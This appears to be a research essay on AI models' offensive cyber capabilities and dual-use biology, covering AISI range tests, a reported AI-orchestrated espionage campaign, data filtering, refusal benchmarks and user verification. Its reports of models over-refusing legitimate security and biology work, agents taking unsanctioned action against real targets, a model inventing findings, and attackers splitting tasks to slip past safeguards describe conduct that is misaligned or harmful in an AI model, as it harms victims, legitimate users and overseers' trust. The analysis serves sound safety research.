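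A long attack is much more likely to succeed if the model can recover from mistakes. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete all of them without a failure about 3% of the time (0.9³²). If it notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole intrusion about 72% of the time (0.99³²). The model is then about 21 times as likely to finish, even though it is no better at any single attempt. The real gain would be smaller, because a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first. A person could also spot the failures, but they would have to stay with the model throughout the attack.

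### Simulated networks, April to December 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether models can carry out attacks from start to finish. It also sets separate hacking challenges, but it considers even the expert-level ones to be tests of isolated skills. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges.

The same model was less reliable on a whole network. AISI's simulation The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way through it.

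Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which the April version had failed to finish. AISI then built harder networks, and in December it published results for the hardest of them in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

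| Published | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, helped review its design. This time AISI did not deliberately leave a way through, so the models had to find one. They started without login details. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research part of the network, but not how to do it.

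*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs. These are long campaigns carried out with no human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but it could still fail on some runs. A model with a 78% chance of success per run would manage twelve in a row about 5% of the time. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra was clearly more dependable on this network than Mythos Preview had been on a much easier one in April.

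Some news coverage compared the model's fastest run, which took just over five hours, with the five months AISI spent building the network. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, this compares breaking into a network with building one. It doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the result doesn't describe the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error also let the models skip part of an early stage, because they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly on simulated machines.

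The network had automatic security software, but nobody was watching or responding to alarms. This may be the most important difference, because a model that works for 15 hours gives defenders plenty of time to notice it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason to think stealth is a weak point. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's tasks about evading detection, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

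The task may also have been harder because the models had no internet access and because a small network without real users offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the models, larger budgets or a person steering them could improve performance.

More long-horizon autonomy may explain why the Astra models completed AISI's whole network and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's other scores seem to support this explanation, because they show that GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good at the individual parts of an attack. On separate tasks, it averaged 94% at simulated network attacks and 85% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both.

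However, a test on which a model scores 100% is too easy to show how much better that model is. Zero Energy may contain a step or two that only the Astra models can do. AISI says that both models did original security research, in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, and that it had never seen this in its earlier networks. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore have lacked skill rather than persistence. AISI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

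A better test of what autonomy adds would pair GPT-5.6 Sol with a person who keeps the attack on track, and see whether the attack still fails. AISI did not run this test or measure how much any of the models would help a human attacker. Its result is strong evidence that a model can now attack a fairly well-protected network alone, but it doesn't show how much of that danger would remain if the model could only answer questions.

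OpenAI gives its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", to models that can either write working exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal. AISI says its test supports the Critical rating that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra, mainly because the test demonstrates the second ability. But either ability is enough, so under OpenAI's rules a model could be rated Critical without being able to run a whole operation.

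With autonomy, agents can also cause harm that no user asked for. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate hacking challenge in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were using models for large parts of real operations more than a year before the Zero Energy test. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

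Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It gives times for two parts of the operation.

| Part of the operation | Claude's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring inside | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes, to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes, to review the findings and approve what to take |

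Even at the upper end, people spent 30 minutes on both parts together, while Claude spent 10 hours. At that rate, one person could supervise the same work against 16 targets in an eight-hour day. People also chose the targets and decided when Claude could use stolen passwords. These decisions took little time, but the campaign could not have gone ahead without them, so share of effort is a poor measure of how much people and Claude each mattered.

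PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that outside experts doubted the 80-90% figure. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. It named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, so outsiders had little to check. Still, the requests came at times at several per second, which is good evidence that people were not typing them one by one.

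The attackers relied mostly on ordinary security-testing tools that anyone can download. The software they wrote themselves connected those tools to Claude. It divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate copies of the model, tracked progress and controlled when the attack moved to the next stage. Written records of Claude's findings let the attackers resume after an interruption.

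Much of the long-horizon autonomy therefore came from the software around the model. Each copy of Claude could work on a bounded task without seeing the wider purpose, and many of the tasks looked legitimate by themselves.

Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks because someone had to check every claim, though attackers can check a password in seconds by trying it.

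### What 832 banned accounts had in common

A single campaign may not be typical, but Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. The technical version of the study counts 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account.

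Investigators have traditionally judged attackers partly by their technical skill, because someone who used many advanced methods was probably well trained or well funded. Anthropic found that skill has become a poorer guide, because a model can supply advanced methods to people who could not have used them before. Orchestration, meaning how far an attacker has connected the stages of an attack into one operation that AI can run, now separates high-risk from low-risk users better than skill does. Users were also applying AI to later and more complex stages of their attacks.

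This counts against the idea that a model's separate skills determine how dangerous its users are. If they did, the most dangerous users would have been those who got the most advanced technical help, regardless of how they combined it.

The study has some weaknesses. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and people who run long operations leave more detail than people who ask a few questions. Anthropic also assigned the risk scores itself, so the result depends partly on what it considered risky. Because an account shows only what someone did with Claude, a user who asked for one program and carried out the rest of the attack by hand might look less dangerous than they were.

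### Whether exploits or whole operations matter more

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic says that faster and broader operations from beginning to end are a greater risk than AI writing exploits at scale, which many commentators focus on. In most of the report's hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated attacks rather than answering questions. People still set the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

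Several of these attacks were fast. One group of criminals used a single stolen access token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. When security products recognised the tools of a Russian espionage group, its AI agents rebuilt the tools until the products no longer detected them. Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's tools, but automation can take that time away.

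Better exploits mainly raise an attack's chance of success, while autonomy can raise the number of attempts. A gang whose one skilled member attacks 50 organisations a year, with a 4% chance of success each time, would break into two on average. A model that doubled the chance of success would raise this to four. Software that ran attacks under that member's supervision might allow 1,000 attempts a year, and the gang would break into 20 organisations even if each attempt had only a 2% chance. The numbers are invented, but they show how autonomy could matter more than better exploits to criminals who will take any victim they can get.

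*The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned on 3 November that old vulnerabilities can now be "discovered and exploited at a scale that was once unimaginable" (Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At the time, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

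Three weeks later the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used software that lets AI agents run hacking tools, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the attackers gained labour from the agents. If known weaknesses are enough to get in, finding and exploiting new ones was not the hardest step for these attackers, and a model that only did that would have added little.

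The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises Anthropic's hacking cases as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". This summary is mostly right, but one group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, also ran an automated search for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One part of the search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

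Exploits may also look unimportant in this report because the attackers were using models that are weaker at writing them, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. The evidence covers only those weaker models, and exploits could matter more once attackers can get a model as good as Mythos Preview. A spy who wants one particular, well-defended target gains nothing from more attempts elsewhere, and a new exploit may be the only thing missing.

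Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases support this only in part. A lone activist attacked political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. But one of the Chinese-speaking operators had worked as an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. As in the biology cases, nobody knows what these people would have achieved without AI.

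### Harm from bounded jobs

These findings show that a model's research skills become much more dangerous in a system that can run a whole attack, but not that the skills are harmless otherwise. The most common use of AI among the 832 banned accounts was making offensive tools. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI for work such as writing malware, software made to damage or spy on computers.

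Writing a malicious program is a bounded task. The user can describe what the program should do, run it, and ask for a correction if it fails. The model doesn't need to know the victim or remember the conversation the next day, and the attacker can then reuse the program without the model. The study doesn't show how many of these programs worked or hurt anyone, or how many of the users could have found something similar online. So it is evidence that attackers want this help, but weaker evidence of how much they gain from it.

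People can also direct an intrusion themselves. In an operation that Anthropic discovered in June 2025, a few months before the espionage campaign, people were still guiding the attacks closely. Taking away a model's autonomy would force attackers to work this way again. That would improve safety by limiting how many organisations a small group could attack at once. It would do less to stop a patient group, such as an intelligence agency, that has one target and enough staff to make every decision.

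A company cannot take that autonomy away just by keeping sessions short or training the model to handle only small tasks. The espionage group had already split its attacks into small tasks, and publicly available software now does much of the same work. The company would also have to recognise when many harmless-looking requests belong to one attack, which is difficult if they come through different accounts and impossible if the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computers.

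## Whether the dangerous skills can be separated from the useful ones

A developer can try to keep a model's useful research skills while removing or restricting any dangerous ones. It can leave material out of the training data, block risky requests, or give only vetted users access to the dangerous skills. How well this works depends on the field and the model's task.

### What an alignment assistant needs

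The hopeful argument centres on AI that helps with alignment research. Such an AI has to write and debug programs, run machine-learning experiments, do mathematics and read papers, but it doesn't need to know how to grow a virus.

| Skill | Does the assistant need it? | Harm it can contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Machine-learning experiments | Yes | Speeding up the development of dangerous models |
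| Mathematics | Yes | Breaking encryption |
| Reading papers | Yes | Planning work in any science, including on pathogens |
| Virology | No | Making or altering viruses |
| Toxicology | No | Choosing or designing poisons |

A developer building an alignment assistant could leave out virology and toxicology and lose almost nothing. The assistant does need programming skill, which includes much of what an attacker wants, because a model has to follow what a program does with its memory to debug it. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came partly from better coding and reasoning, which the assistant also needs.

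The dangerous and useful parts of mathematics are harder to separate. Alignment research uses probability and linear algebra more than the number theory used in codebreaking, so a developer might leave the literature on codebreaking out of the training data. But a model that can prove new theorems might work out some of the missing results.

Whether a model can do without a dangerous skill depends as much on the model's job as on the skill's field. An assistant for vaccine research needs virology as much as an alignment assistant needs programming, so removing its knowledge of virology would ruin it.

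### Leaving material out of the training data

A model can learn dangerous skills that its developer never explicitly trained it for. Anthropic says it never explicitly trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, yet they beat specialised models at this. To prevent such skills, a developer probably has to remove the training data that produces them.

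In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried filtering dual-use biology out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words such as "pathogen". Removing all the flagged documents eliminated about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller, more carefully chosen set used at the end of training. In a gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the smaller set and restored those it judged harmless, so only 5% of that set was removed. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

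The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of weapons-related biology. On a multiple-choice version, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in performance on unrelated subjects. The effect of filtering also withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

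But the unfiltered model was not an expert. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it answered half the questions on a public four-choice test correctly, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They dropped the easily guessed questions from their own measurements, but the study still can't show how filtering would affect a model that outscores virologists.

Removing whole documents from the training data is crude, because a few dangerous sentences may sit in an otherwise useful paper. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual word fragments instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous field and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th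 of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power.

On medical exam questions the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, while their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. Medicine overlaps heavily with biology, so this suggests that developers can remove one skill without much damage to closely related ones. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in much larger models.

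Filtering removes knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers, and these scores don't measure that loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a separate database of the missing material, because their filtered models could still use information supplied to them. The method's main weakness is that other people can supply that information too. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who already has the information gains little from the model, but the trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests that novices gain a lot from having a model find and combine the literature. An alignment assistant has to be good at reading papers, and it can apply that skill to papers on any subject.

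The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Virology and hacking fit this pattern. Much of virology consists of facts that a program can recognise by their vocabulary. Writing exploits is closer to a behaviour, because it uses what every good programmer knows about memory and data for a hostile purpose.

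Programming skills can also be applied to biology. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report that a non-biologist with a coding agent partly undid a data-filtering safeguard on an open genome model in a weekend. However, they think the actual risk from that model is low.

### Blocking requests in software security

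When a skill has to stay in the model, the developer can still have it refuse particular requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models do this, using 430 tasks based on vulnerable software. For each task, it separately asked the models to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept, and write an exploit.

They counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts scored each one by how much work would remain to turn it into an attack. By these scores, 157 were fairly safe and 273 were risky. The scores seem to reflect real risk, because one model wrote the exploit in 15 of 27 tasks on its own and in 26 when given a working proof of concept from the riskiest group.

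In total, 587 requests were safe and 703 were risky. Five of the seven closed models, which are available only through their developers, refused all the risky requests, but they did so by refusing every proof of concept, safe or not. A model that does this can accept at most 430 of the 587 safe requests, or 73%. GPT-6 Astra accepted 72%. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 38%, so it also refused nearly half of the requests to explain a flaw.

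The two remaining closed models accepted some requests for proofs of concept, but did poorly at separating the safer from the riskier. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safer requests (93%) than of the riskier ones (76%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused few of either kind.

Experts also find this line hard to draw. When two experts scored the same proof of concept, they put it on the same side of the line 82% of the time. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore be on requests that a sensible security team would also disagree about.

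Honest users can't always get a safe request accepted by explaining why they need it. In a smaller test with 50 of the tasks, Opus 5.5 accepted 53% of safe requests when the user gave no reason, and between 37% and 51% when the user mentioned a legitimate purpose, such as a lab assignment or a job on a security team.

Such refusals hindered Hugging Face's defence after OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. The company found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models that it ran itself.

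Almost all of the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came not from the models themselves but from the provider's filters, which either blocked the request or passed it to another model. So the models still have the skill, and the developer controls access to it. A developer can adjust a filter in days without retraining the model, but the filter works only while the developer runs the model.

### Blocking requests in biology

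SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the Virology Capabilities Test, has proposed a finer division for biology. For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists wrote 542 questions in three groups, each with its own rule about who should get an answer.

| Group | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Only specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
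| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Harmless biology | 144 | Everyone |

Each of 52 models received every question ten times, as if from an ordinary user, so it should have refused the 398 dangerous questions and answered the 144 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, refused 96% of the dangerous questions but answered only 76% of the harmless ones. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and many of these also answered most of the dangerous ones.

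The harmless questions that the strictest models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so a virologist might run into these refusals every day, while an alignment researcher would hardly notice them.

Developers can sometimes make a model refuse more dangerous questions without making it much less willing to answer harmless ones. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. But GPT-5.5 became 15 points more permissive over the same period, so a filter that works today may not work next month. The test also checks only whether an answer contains what the user asked for, not whether it is correct, so it can't show how much harm the refusals prevent.

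In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026), the provider blocked 33% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one set of legitimate biology questions, but none to Gemini 3.5 or OpenAI's o4-mini. Opus 4.8 refused only about 11% to 14% of the harmless questions in *BioTIER*, so how often legitimate users are turned away evidently depends a great deal on what they ask.

Mahato compared dual-use and harmless questions on the same topics and found that a Claude Opus model blocked the dual-use ones 55 percentage points more often. But Mahato had set 20% as the largest acceptable share of harmless questions to block, and could not show that the safeguards stayed within that limit on 104 new pairs of questions. Adding a second filter after the provider's didn't help, because it can't restore an answer the provider has already withheld. Mahato concludes that the safeguards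 are selective, but does not claim that they reduce biological risk.

### Passing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic tried a milder approach with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into another model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

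This limits the user to what the weaker model can do. Xiao and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 is much closer to the Mythos models at causing crashes than at writing exploits. The limit is therefore useful in software security, since it hinders someone who wants an exploit a lot but has fairly little effect on someone who wants to reproduce a crash and repair it.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to another model. That average doesn't show which users are affected. If, hypothetically, 4% of sessions were about biology and all of those switched but no others did, the average would be 4%, yet biologists would never get an answer from the model they had chosen.

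Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in August that a new classifier had cut these switches by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of separating dangerous questions from useful ones with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A narrower filter also has drawbacks, as the toxin projects showed.

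Anthropic has drawn a sharper line between useful and dangerous skills in software. Its *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, says users may now have the model search for vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Partly as a result, users of the company's programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filters. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to try to break into their systems, still get the weaker model.

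The safeguards also cause smaller problems for users. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a web page or file that the model reads can set off the classifier, even if the user typed nothing suspicious. The company also charges for some blocked requests, including ones in biology, to discourage organised attacks on its safeguards.

The most awkward restriction for an alignment assistant is on AI research. At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden limit on its use for such research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew it after a backlash that began within hours. A later, visible version covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many computers. Most alignment researchers don't need help designing chips, but those who train large models may well need help building training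 systems, as would anyone trying to build a more dangerous model.

### Checking who the user is

Since safe and dangerous requests can look the same, developers have started to check who is making them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this in April as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to the tools.

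| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on some models |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Red | Companies only | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialised security models |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals, in three tiers | Fewer blocks on security work |
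| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Mythos models with looser biology filters |

For Daybreak, OpenAI may ask about an applicant's organisation, its security skills and the defensive work it plans to do. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and some safeguards remain. For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable identity and employer, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also has a programme for selected institutions that considers their biosafety and security controls, and OpenAI still blocks help with weapons after approval.

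The burden falls mostly on people outside large organisations. An independent security researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Daybreak Red, which is needed to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. At Anthropic, subscribers without an enterprise or developer account can apply for only one of the three security tiers. The company has also required participants to let it keep their data, which some clients' contracts may forbid. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it. A competent virologist at a small institute abroad could therefore wait months for help that a rival at one of those organisations already had.

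These checks establish who someone is and where they work, which is only weak evidence of what they intend. The army researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters would probably have passed. A state weapons laboratory can also present itself as a public health institute. Still, the checks keep out most people with no scientific reason to ask, and the people who pass know that the company can identify them. A filter based only on the wording of a request can't do either.

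### Models that anyone can download

Filters and identity checks do little to prevent misuse of an open-weight model, because its developer no longer controls how people run it. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* each refused at most ten of the 1,290 requests. They correctly completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. They were also the most useful for safe requests, largely because they seldom refused. In *BioTIER*, the best open-weight model refused 47% of the questions it should have refused.

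If a subject is filtered out of a model's training data, every copy of the model lacks that knowledge. The developer of an open-weight alignment research assistant could therefore leave out virology and keep nearly everything its users want. The developer could not leave out programming, which those users need, and once the model was public, could not check who was using that skill or block their requests.
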